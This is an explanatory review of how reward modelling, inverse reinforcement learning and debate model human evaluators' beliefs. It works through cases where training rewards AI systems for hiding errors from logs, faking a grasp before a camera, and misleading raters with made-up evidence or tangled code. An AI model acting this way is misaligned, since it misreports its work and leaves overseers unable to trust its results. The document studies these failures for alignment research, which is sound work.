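# What Alignment Methods Assume About Human Beliefs: Reward Modelling, Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Debate

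## How human beliefs enter value learning

Value learning is a branch of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It has systems infer what people want from their choices, because goals that designers write by hand tend to go wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over instead. Anyone watching would have seen that this was wrong, which is the argument for having systems learn from human observers.

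Reward modelling from human feedback, inverse reinforcement learning and debate each have to assume something about what people believed when they gave a rating, acted or judged a debate. This assumption often goes unstated.

### States, actions, returns and policies

The methods share a vocabulary with reinforcement learning, the field in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. For a robot hand above a table with a ball on it, the state would include the position of every joint and of the ball. An action is what the system does next, such as closing a finger. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from start to end.

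A reward function R assigns a number to each state. The return of a trajectory, G, is the sum of these numbers, often with later ones counting for less. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) writes G as the sum of γᵗ × R(sₜ) over the time steps t, where sₜ is the state at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

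In value learning, the return represents how good a trajectory is by a person's own standards, and the learner does not know it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes why an evaluator (a person who rates or compares behaviour) may struggle to report the return as a number. The evaluator may see only part of the trajectory, or may see all of it but lack the skill to assess it, as with a long attempted proof. Even an evaluator who understands the trajectory perfectly may have no explicit number in mind. The methods therefore collect feedback that is easier to give.

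### What each method takes and produces

Reward modelling learns from human comparisons of behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), evaluators watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They marked one clip as better, called the two equal, or said that they could not compare them. The researchers trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict these answers, while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy to score well on the network's predictions. Evaluators then compared new clips from the improving policy. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Developers have since applied this method or close variants to ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude, under the name reinforcement learning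 from human feedback (RLHF).

Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations, or records of a person's actions, and infers a reward function that would explain them. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that how much an error matters depends on what the reward function is used for. An engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert can tolerate a reward function that misdescribes the expert's aims as long as the copying improves, but someone who wants to find out what the expert values cannot.

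Debate learns from human verdicts. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge names the winner. Both systems are trained to win, and one side's win is the other's loss. Training produces a policy for answering questions, and users can then take its answers without running the debate. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, as in reward modelling.

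Irving and colleagues arrange the methods by how difficult the task is for a person. A person can demonstrate some tasks. For others, such as a robot's backflip, they cannot demonstrate the task but can recognise success. Debate is proposed for questions where the person needs help to tell a good answer from a subtly flawed one. As tasks get harder, the person has less first-hand knowledge of what they are judging, so their judgement depends more on what they believe about it.

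### The standard choice model

To get from a choice back to a value, a learner needs a choice model, an assumed formula that links a person's values to their choices. The usual one for comparisons is:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (return of A − return of B))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number x into a probability. The parameter β sets how closely choices follow returns. At β = 0 the person picks either trajectory with equal probability, and with a very large β they nearly always pick the one with the higher return. If β = 1 and A's return is 2 higher than B's, the probability that the person picks A is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

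This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Christiano and colleagues liken it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' scores predicts who will win. With more than two options it becomes the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of each option is proportional to e raised to the power β × return. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses this general form to cover demonstrations as well as comparisons, treating a demonstrator as choosing from all the trajectories they could have produced. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may get this unseen set of options wrong. A commuter who has never heard of a shorter road has not rejected it, but the formula would treat it as rejected.

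The learner uses the formula in reverse, to infer values from choices. If people choose A over B 88% of the time and β is 1, then A must be worth about 2 more than B. Lang and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Skalse and others showing that, with unlimited data, the choice probabilities determine the return of every trajectory up to an added constant, which does not affect which policy is best. This guarantee holds only if the formula describes how people actually choose.

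The formula allows for some mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for more by assuming a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which would lower the 0.88 above to about 0.84. Random errors are fairly harmless, since they favour neither clip and a learner can average over them. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) object that people depart from the best choice more systematically than this, and they name persistent false beliefs among the causes. An evaluator with a false belief errs in the same direction every time, so collecting more comparisons makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

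### Judging the outcome one believes in

The standard formula has no term for what the person saw or how they interpreted it. Jeon and colleagues make this step explicit with a grounding function, which maps each option a person can choose to the robot behaviour it stands for. In general, the function can return a probability distribution over behaviours. For comparisons and demonstrations, they set it to the identity, which assumes that an evaluator who picks clip A has judged exactly the trajectory it shows.

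Lang and colleagues put a belief in place of the identity. The evaluator sees an observation, such as a video or a log file, and assigns probabilities to the trajectories that might lie behind it. They then choose by the return they expect:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (return expected on seeing A − return expected on seeing B))

The expected return is the average return over the possible trajectories, weighted by the probability the evaluator assigns to each. If the evaluator is certain of what happened and is correct, this reduces to the standard formula.

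Errors arise when people choose by the belief-weighted formula but the learner uses the standard one. People judge the outcome they believe occurred, and the learner attributes that judgment to the outcome that actually occurred. Lang and colleagues show that when a given trajectory always produces the same observation, the learner recovers the return as it appears to the evaluator, so the policy that scores best is the one whose behaviour looks best. Their evaluators are still idealised, because they apply the Boltzmann formula to what they believe. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't do this, and call the assumption optimistic because they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

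### The robot hand

Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray reported a simple case in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping the ball. The post gives no figures for how often this misled the evaluators, so all the numbers in the calculation below are invented.

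Suppose a real grasp has a return of 5, hovering and a visible miss each have a return of 0, and β is 1. On screen, a grasp and a hover look the same. An evaluator who sees either one believes with probability 0.8 that the hand is holding the ball, so they expect a return of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.

Now the evaluator compares a hover with a visible miss. The two are equally worthless, so someone who knew what had happened would pick each half the time. This evaluator picks the hover with probability sigmoid(4), about 0.98. A learner that uses the standard formula therefore assigns hovering a reward 4 higher than missing, which is 4 if a miss scores 0. A real grasp also gets 4, because the evaluator cannot tell it from a hover.

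Even if a real grasp and a convincing hover earn the same reward, training can favour hovering because it is easier. If the half-trained hand grasps the ball in 50% of its attempts and visibly misses in the others, but hovers convincingly in 90% of its attempts to hover, then hovering earns more reward on average.

| Policy (invented numbers) | Average score from the reward model | Average return by the evaluator's own standards |
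|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Hover | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0 |

Training therefore favours hovering, even without any intention to mislead, because the algorithm only reinforces what scores well. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for behaviour that scores better in training by making the evaluator overestimate it more.

The evaluator's belief of 0.8 may have been reasonable at first. If four in five such pictures had come from real grasps, a value of 4 would have been right on average. Lang and colleagues find that an ideal reasoner who knows exactly which policy produced the behaviour would make estimates that are correct on average, but they call this case unrealistic. In the example, training moves the policy towards hovering while the evaluator's belief stays at 0.8.

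OpenAI dealt with the robot hand by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. This corrected the evaluators' belief, whereas Lang and Forré would change the choice model. If the model accounted for evaluators mistaking the hover for a grasp, the learner could attribute their approval to grasping. That would require information about what the evaluators believed, which a click on the better of two clips does not record.

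### Other beliefs, other assumptions

The robot hand misled people about what had happened, but evaluators also form beliefs about what will happen next. Christiano and colleagues' formula adds up reward over the clip alone, so it leaves out what evaluators expected the robot to do after the clip ended. A similar gap appears when a person switches a robot off. Jeon and colleagues treat this as a choice between stopping and the trajectory the robot was going to carry out, but the person can only compare stopping with what they expect the robot to do. If they wrongly expect harm, the learner infers a lower reward for a harmless plan.

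Ratings also depend on what people think of the system's abilities. In an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), participants trained an on-screen dog and rated each of its moves with a slider. The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour to compare ratings of the same move after different histories. People tended to rate the move positively if the dog had behaved badly before, and negatively otherwise. The average rating after bad behaviour was only slightly above zero. Still, a learner that treats each rating as a fixed property of the move would classify the same move as both good and bad.

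Demonstrators act on beliefs about the world. Evans and colleagues describe a person who takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café. The person may be avoiding a tempting doughnut shop, or may have wanted a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. A learner that assumes the person has full knowledge rules out the noodle-shop explanation. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) describe assuming that people act near-optimally as a big limitation when those people are still learning how to act well.

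In debate, the relevant human beliefs are about which claims are true. Irving and colleagues explicitly assume that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

| What the belief is about | Where it enters | Usual assumption |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Comparisons of behaviour | The evaluator judges the trajectory that occurred |
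| What will follow | Comparisons of short clips | The evaluator judges only what the clip contains |
| What the system can do | Ratings during training | The rating depends on the action, whatever the evaluator expects of the system |
| How the world works | Demonstrations | The demonstrator knows the relevant facts and errs only at random |
| Which claims are true | Verdicts in debates | An opponent's reply can correct any false belief that would decide the verdict |

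## Evaluators who do not see everything the system did

The robot hand fooled people who saw it from one camera angle. Evaluators of software assistants often see even less. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT users, who rate an answer without seeing the web pages the model read to produce it. OpenAI's privacy policy lets the company train on such ratings. As assistants take on longer tasks, checking everything they did will take more time than evaluators have. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what training produces when evaluators can judge a trajectory well but see only part of it.

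### An installation task

In the paper's main example, an assistant has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. The drivers always install, while CUDA installs with probability p. Once the drivers are installed, the assistant can stop, run an installation command that reports success or failure in a log, or run the same command with an addition that discards error messages. With that addition, successes still appear in the log but failures don't. The evaluator reads only the log.

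Installing the drivers is worth 1 to the evaluator and installing CUDA is worth 10. A failed CUDA installation is worth -5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r, because people may mind having failures hidden from them. If the log ends after the message about the drivers, the assistant either stopped there or hid a failed CUDA installation. Lang and colleagues write p_H for the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure. The table uses r = 1 and p_H = 0.5.

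| What happened | True return | What the log shows | Return the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the drivers | 1 | Drivers installed | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Drivers installed | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | −4 | Drivers installed, CUDA failed | −4 |
| CUDA installed, with either command | 11 | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |

The belief matrix B has a row for every possible observation and a column for every trajectory. Each entry is the probability the evaluator assigns to that trajectory after seeing that observation. In the row for the ambiguous log, "stopped" has probability 1 − p_H, "hidden failure" has p_H and every other trajectory has 0. Multiplying B by the list of true returns gives the return the evaluator expects after each observation. The general results allow any probabilities that add up to 1 in each row, however the evaluator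 arrived at them.

The last column of the table is the observation return, G_obs. It assigns to each trajectory the return that an evaluator expects on seeing what that trajectory produced:

G_obs(trajectory) = (B · G)(observation of that trajectory)

Stopping gets the same observation return as hiding a failure, although the evaluator would value the two 6 points apart if they knew which had happened.

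### Why training maximises appearance

Suppose the evaluator compares a hidden failure with a logged one. From the logs, they expect −2 from the hidden failure and −4 from the logged one, so with β = 1 they prefer the hidden failure about 88% of the time. Inverting the standard formula gives ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2, so the learner assigns hiding a failure a value 2 higher than reporting it, although by the evaluator's own standards hiding is worth 1 less.

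The same calculation works for every pair, so the learner can fix one trajectory as a reference, compare all the others with it, and divide each logarithm by β to get every trajectory's observation return, up to an added constant. Averaging G_obs over the trajectories a policy produces gives the policy's apparent return, J_obs, just as averaging G gives its true return, J. It follows, as Lang and colleagues state in Proposition 4.1, that with deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons, the policies that count as optimal after training are those that maximise J_obs.

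"Deterministic" means that a given trajectory always produces the same observation, though several trajectories may share one, as in the example. If the same trajectory could produce different observations, the learner's data would be choice frequencies averaged over those observations. The log-odds of an averaged probability generally differ from the average of the log-odds, so the learner would no longer recover G_obs exactly. The proof also assumes that the learner can assign any return to each trajectory. A reward model that must compute returns by summing rewards for single states may be unable to reproduce G_obs.

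A learner might also favour the true return for reasons outside the data. Lang and Forré note that research on weak-to-strong generalisation, where a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, starts from the same mismatch. It relies on the learner's inductive biases, its built-in preferences for some explanations over others, to lead it to the true return anyway. In the installation task, those biases would have to outweigh the data. If evaluators chose according to the true returns, they would prefer the hidden failure to the logged one 27% of the time, but they prefer it 88% of the time.

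Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem, even though it trains a policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Lang and colleagues extend their analysis to DPO using a theorem by Hejna and Sadigh about inverse preference learning, a more general method. That method converges to a policy that maximises the implicit reward function that best matches the evaluator's choices. If those choices are based on partial observations, the implicit return is again G_obs.

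### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each trajectory:

overestimation error E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

With the numbers above, the evaluator overestimates a hidden failure by 3 and underestimates an early stop by 3. A policy's overestimation error and underestimation error are the averages of each kind of error over its trajectories. The definitions of both failures compare the trained policy with a reference policy, and Lang and colleagues use a truly optimal policy as the reference.

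A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's.

A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower than the reference policy's. The policy leaves the evaluator better informed, which is normally good, but it gives up more return to do so than the information is worth. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

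Theorem 4.5 connects these definitions to training. If observations are deterministic, a policy that is optimal by apparent return but not by true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is optimal by true return but not by apparent return.

At most one of the two errors can be above zero for a given trajectory, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Taking averages, a policy's overestimation minus its underestimation equals J_obs − J. The policy that training selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have higher overestimation or lower underestimation. Higher overestimation counts as deceptive inflation because J_obs is also higher. Lower underestimation counts as overjustification because J is also lower.

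In the installation task with p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, the averages are:

| After installing the drivers | True return J | Apparent return J_obs | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Hiding errors looks best to the evaluator, even though logging them gives the highest true return. Switching from logging to hiding raises apparent return by 1 and lowers true return by 0.5, so overestimation rises by 1.5.

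*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound. It calls J_obs − J the evaluation error and shows that if a worse policy looks best to the evaluator, its evaluation error must exceed the best policy's by at least the difference in their true returns. The theorem does not apply when the policy that looks best is also the best.

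The argument does not require training to reach an exact optimum, which it rarely does. Lang and colleagues' supporting lemma covers any two policies where one looks better than the other but is actually worse. Optimality only guarantees that when training goes wrong, it produces such a pair.

The names of the two failures suggest more than their definitions require. Consider a variant of one of Lang and colleagues' smaller examples, with invented returns and four outcomes. A is worth 10 and B is worth −20, and the evaluator cannot tell them apart. C is worth 4 and D is worth 2, and the evaluator cannot tell these apart either. If the evaluator considers both members of each pair equally likely, the first pair looks worth −5 and the second 3, so training selects an outcome from the second pair. Suppose it selects C, because attempts at D sometimes end in B. Compared with A, the evaluator's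 underestimate has shrunk from 15 to 1 and the true return has fallen from 10 to 4. Those two changes meet the definition of overjustification, even though the system has not tried to justify anything to the evaluator. Because the evaluator still underrates the policy, an audit that checked only for overrating would not detect the problem.

### When hiding errors pays

Both CUDA commands produce the same log when the installation succeeds. The choice between them therefore depends on what the evaluator makes of a failure. Hiding scores better if a silent log looks better than a reported failure:

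(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r) > −4

This simplifies to p_H < 5 / (5 + r). Training selects the command that hides errors when suspicion is below this threshold and the command that logs them when it is above, provided the installation is worth attempting. The chance of success does not affect the threshold.

| Extra cost of a hidden failure, r | Suspicion needed for honest logging |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.83 |
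| 5 | above 0.50 |
| 20 | above 0.20 |

With r = 1, an evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure still rewards concealment, because they expect −3.8 from the silent log and −4 from the reported failure. The reported failure is certainly bad, while the silent log leaves some chance that nothing went wrong. The more evaluators mind concealment, the less sure of it they need to be to rate a silent log below a reported failure.

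Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by simulation. They gave a reward model the exact choice probabilities of a simulated evaluator for every pair of trajectories, then computed the best policy for the learned rewards. With p set to 0.5 and r and p_H varied, the learned policy switched from hiding to logging where the formula predicts. This confirms that ordinary reward learning arrives at G_obs when the evaluator follows the assumed choice formula, as the simulated evaluator does by construction. It does not test whether real evaluators choose this way.

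### When the evaluator is too suspicious

A more suspicious evaluator does not always lead to a better policy. If CUDA installs less than a third of the time, attempting it is not worth the risk, and the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But training never selects that policy if success is possible at all. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while trying and hiding any failure sometimes produces a visible success instead. Hiding errors therefore looks better to the evaluator than stopping, whatever the evaluator believes about silent logs.

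Take p = 0.1, r = 1 and a very suspicious evaluator with p_H = 0.9. Stopping has a true return of 1 but looks worth −4.4 to the evaluator. Trying and hiding errors looks worth −2.86. Trying and logging errors has a true return of −2.5 and also looks worth −2.5, the highest apparent value of the three. The trained assistant therefore attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten, because logging the errors shows the evaluator that it did not hide a failure.

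In Lang and colleagues' second example, the system can give up some reward to show the evaluator that it succeeded. After installing Python, the assistant may install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The ordinary command reports only errors, so the log is silent after a successful installation, just as it would be if the assistant had stopped. A verbose command also reports successes, but its output is long and the evaluator would rather not read it. Counting only what happens after Python is installed, a successful installation is worth 5, or 5 − r if the output is verbose, and a failure is worth −1. The evaluator believes with probability p_D that a silent log means success.

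Stopping then looks worth 5 × p_D, and the verbose command looks worth its true average, p × (6 − r) − 1. The learned policy switches from stopping to the verbose command when p_D falls below a fifth of that average, which is 0.3 when p = 0.5 and r = 1.

| After installing Python | True return | Apparent return, p_D = 0.1 | Apparent return, p_D = 0.9 | Apparent return, p_D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
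| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Install quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Install with verbose output | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An evaluator with p_D = 0.1 gets long logs they did not want, which is overjustification. An evaluator with p_D = 0.9 gets an assistant that skips the installation but still gets credit for it. This is both deceptive inflation and overjustification, because the evaluator slightly underestimated the quiet installation and does not underestimate stopping at all. In this example too, simulations matched the predicted switch, except in four settings where the learned policy used verbose output although the formula predicted stopping.

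The quiet installation is the best policy, but training never selects it, because to the evaluator it looks the same as stopping when it succeeds and worse when it fails. The evaluator's level of trust only determines which of the two worse policies training selects instead.

### Accurate beliefs that go out of date

These failures can occur even when the evaluator is rational. In the last column of the table, the evaluator's belief is correct. If the assistant currently installs NumPy quietly every time, a silent log does mean success, so p_D should be 1. The evaluator then values this policy at 2 on average, which is its true return. But they would value stopping at 5, although it is worth nothing. Training therefore moves the assistant towards stopping, and the belief becomes outdated, as it did with the robot hand.

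An ideal reasoner who always knew the exact policy would avoid this, even if observations were random. Lang and colleagues prove that averaging such an evaluator's beliefs over all the observations a policy produces recovers the true probabilities of its trajectories, so mistakes about individual trajectories cancel out. This evaluator could even ignore the observations and calculate the policy's average return directly. But the mistakes cancel only if the beliefs fit the policy being evaluated, whereas a reward model carries over the beliefs that evaluators held when they made their comparisons.

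According to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024), a person can form calibrated beliefs, meaning beliefs whose probabilities match the true frequencies, if they understand the environment and know the system's policy. If the policy changes between rounds, it is enough to know the initial policy and the rule that updates it. A well-calibrated prior over possible policies can replace exact knowledge. Evaluators of a large neural network have neither this knowledge nor such a prior.

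Collecting fresh comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, lets evaluators see the new behaviour, but only through the same observations. They still cannot tell from silent logs which runs failed. An evaluator might notice that reported failures had disappeared and become suspicious, but this new belief would not necessarily bring back the best behaviour. For example, an evaluator who learned that the NumPy assistant had stopped trying would lower p_D towards 0, and training would shift the assistant to verbose logs.

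### Testing the modelling choices

Lang and colleagues assume one evaluator with fixed values and fixed beliefs. They defend the fixed values by arguing that companies give evaluators common instructions, such as a model specification. That defence is weaker for beliefs, because two people who follow the same instructions can still differ over what a silent log means, and one person may change their mind after catching a hidden error. The model cannot represent such a change because it treats the evaluator as stateless, meaning that their answer to one comparison does not depend on earlier ones. An evaluator who learned during a session could become suspicious enough to cross the threshold, or relax after several logs with nothing hidden. The thresholds therefore describe one settled belief, and a real group of evaluators would have no single p_H to put into the formula.

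Lang and colleagues give a case where standard training fails whatever rule evaluators use to choose between observations, so the Boltzmann formula matters less than it might seem. The assistant has three actions. The best one usually leads to an outcome that looks the same as a worse action's outcome, but occasionally it leads to the third action's outcome instead. Because the first two outcomes look alike, any feedback gives them the same score. If that score is higher than the third outcome's, training favors the worse action, which never leads to the third outcome. If it is lower, training favors the third action. The quiet NumPy installation fails for much the same reason. The formula determines the numerical thresholds, but the underlying problem is that two trajectories of different value get the same score.

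Noisy choice alone can also give an assistant a reason to withhold information. Emmons and colleagues describe a person choosing between two settings of a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual page that gives the exact values, or a summary that only identifies the better setting. With the summary, a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 compares an expected 4 with 0 and picks correctly 98% of the time, for an average of about 3.93. With the manual, they pick correctly only 73% of the time when the better setting is worth 1, and their average falls to about 3.86. An assistant that shares the person's goals should therefore show the summary, even though the person's beliefs are calibrated in both cases. It is doubtful that this tells us much about real people, since the formula assumes that they become careless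 when little is at stake, even if the manual makes clear which setting is better.

In Lang and colleagues' model, observations depend only on the state of the environment and not directly on the system's actions. The behaviour they study seems to violate this assumption, but their example satisfies it by treating "failed with an error message" and "failed without one" as different states, so the choice of command affects the log through the state it leads to. They set aside systems that tell people about their own results, such as one that manages someone's assets and reports gains that never happened. Li and colleagues allow the observation to depend on the whole trajectory, including the actions, and their bound still holds because the proof uses only the difference between apparent and true returns. There is still no account of how people decide whether to believe a system's report, which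 would determine the entries in B.

*RLHS* (2025) points out that even the true return, as Lang and colleagues define it, counts value only within the interaction. It leaves out what happens afterwards, when a person acts on what the system told them.

Including the person's next decision can reverse the incentive. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is switched off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA is there and loses 2 if it is not. With no log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. If the assistant switches logging on first, the person runs the experiment only after a success, for an average gain of 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors. The person still has a limited view of what the assistant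 does, but the assistant's reward depends on how the experiment turns out, not on how good the log looks. The example assumes that the assistant already shares the person's reward, which is what reward modelling is supposed to achieve.

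## Language models trained on mistaken ratings

Lang and colleagues tested their predictions only on simulated evaluators. To test whether real people's mistakes affect a model in the same way, researchers need tasks with known correct answers. They can then compare how often people approve of the model's answers with how often those answers are correct, before and after training.

People may approve a wrong answer because they lack a fact that would settle the question, as with the silent log. They may have the fact but lack the time or skill to use it. Or invented evidence or a tidy argument may persuade them to accept a wrong answer that they would have rejected had it been clumsier. Developers need to know which cause applies, because giving evaluators access to a log won't help if they have no time to read it.

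### Reading questions and programs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now several generations old. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages came from the QuALITY dataset and averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

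The researchers first trained the models to imitate examples and then applied reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried two reward models. One learned from people who had judged arguments about such passages without a time limit. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

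For the main study, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

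| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

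Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares one wrong answer with another. The pattern resembles deceptive inflation, except that the comparison is with the earlier model rather than an optimal policy.

Evaluators had the same access and time limit for both versions, so the rise in the last column must come from the answers. People didn't try less hard either, since readers used their full three minutes for both versions and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). Lack of time probably does explain many of the mistakes that evaluators made before training, because hardly anyone can read 3,700 words in three minutes. But the study had no untimed group, and Wen and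 colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare evaluators of different ability, so we can't tell how much of the 24-point rise in the first row would remain if people had an hour.

The evaluators' comments give some idea of what persuaded them. The reading model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, some of this evidence was irrelevant, and the model sometimes switched partway through from defending one option to defending the other. After training, it defended one option throughout and cited plausible statistics. The programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their own tests, which the programs passed.

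In one such case, the later program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier one 58.3%, yet it was the earlier one that failed the evaluator's first test. In another, the later program passed 26.8% and the earlier one none. All-or-nothing scoring counts all of these programs as simply wrong. Some of the extra approval in programming may therefore have gone to programs that had improved, though not enough to be correct.

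As a control, the researchers trained models on correctness and had people evaluate answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than before. For programming, the comparison is fairly clean because the main change was to base the reward on all the tests instead of two. The reading control is harder to interpret because training did not reward the model's arguments, which were mostly unconvincing. Evaluators also often marked themselves unsure, which the study counts as disapproval.

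### A reward model without the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the reading experiments and found two problems that the original paper does not discuss. During training, neither reward model received the passage, so both scored a question, two options and an argument without the text needed to check the argument. The model being trained did receive the passage, but the code cut it off after 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, and it classified about 86–88% of the cut ones as too short to settle the question.

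A model in that position can still learn to make its answers sound right, although it cannot learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not have distinguished a correct answer from a wrong one. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and then argued for it.

They next gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, and had the model reason before it answered. They tested this only with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

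Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text entirely explains why reward rose in the original setup without any gain in accuracy, but one of their own runs makes this doubtful. When they removed the text again and kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as reward rose. Missing text was therefore not enough to reproduce the original pattern, and the change of model or prompts must also have mattered. They did not test those two changes separately, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

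The re-analysis also did not repeat the human evaluation. The corrected model is right 72% of the time, and nobody has measured how often people would approve its wrong answers. The re-analysis gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training would do as much damage as the original figures suggest, but it doesn't show that the corrected model's mistakes are easy to spot.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defend the limited information as a deliberate imitation of real evaluation, in which people cannot check everything. That is a fair description of some raters, but a reward model that never receives the passage resembles a rater who never opens it, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators had it on the screen. The reading experiments therefore combine two causes. Missing information in the reward model shaped the training, and the human study then measured persuasion under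 time pressure.

The programming experiment has a milder version of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, a limit that may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. This experiment is still the better evidence of the two, because the reward did depend on whether the program worked, although only two easy tests checked this.

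### Rating advice before its consequences are known

In *RLHS*, the missing fact lies in the future. A shopper who rates a sales assistant at the end of a conversation has to predict whether the purchase will turn out well, and the assistant has just influenced that prediction. The paper calls the resulting score the foresight value:

foresight value = average value of the outcomes, weighted by what the person believes after the conversation

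hindsight value = average value of the outcomes, weighted by a world model's predictions

Here, a world model is a system that predicts what happens after the person acts. The conversation can still affect the hindsight value by changing what the person buys, but it can no longer affect how good a given purchase appears.

The researchers built a simulated marketplace to compare the two kinds of feedback. The assistant sees a table with the prices and eight features of three products, such as televisions. The shopper needs one feature but cannot see the table, so they have to ask the assistant. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product without the feature is worth −1. Buying a product with the feature is worth the price of the cheapest product that has it, divided by the price the shopper paid.

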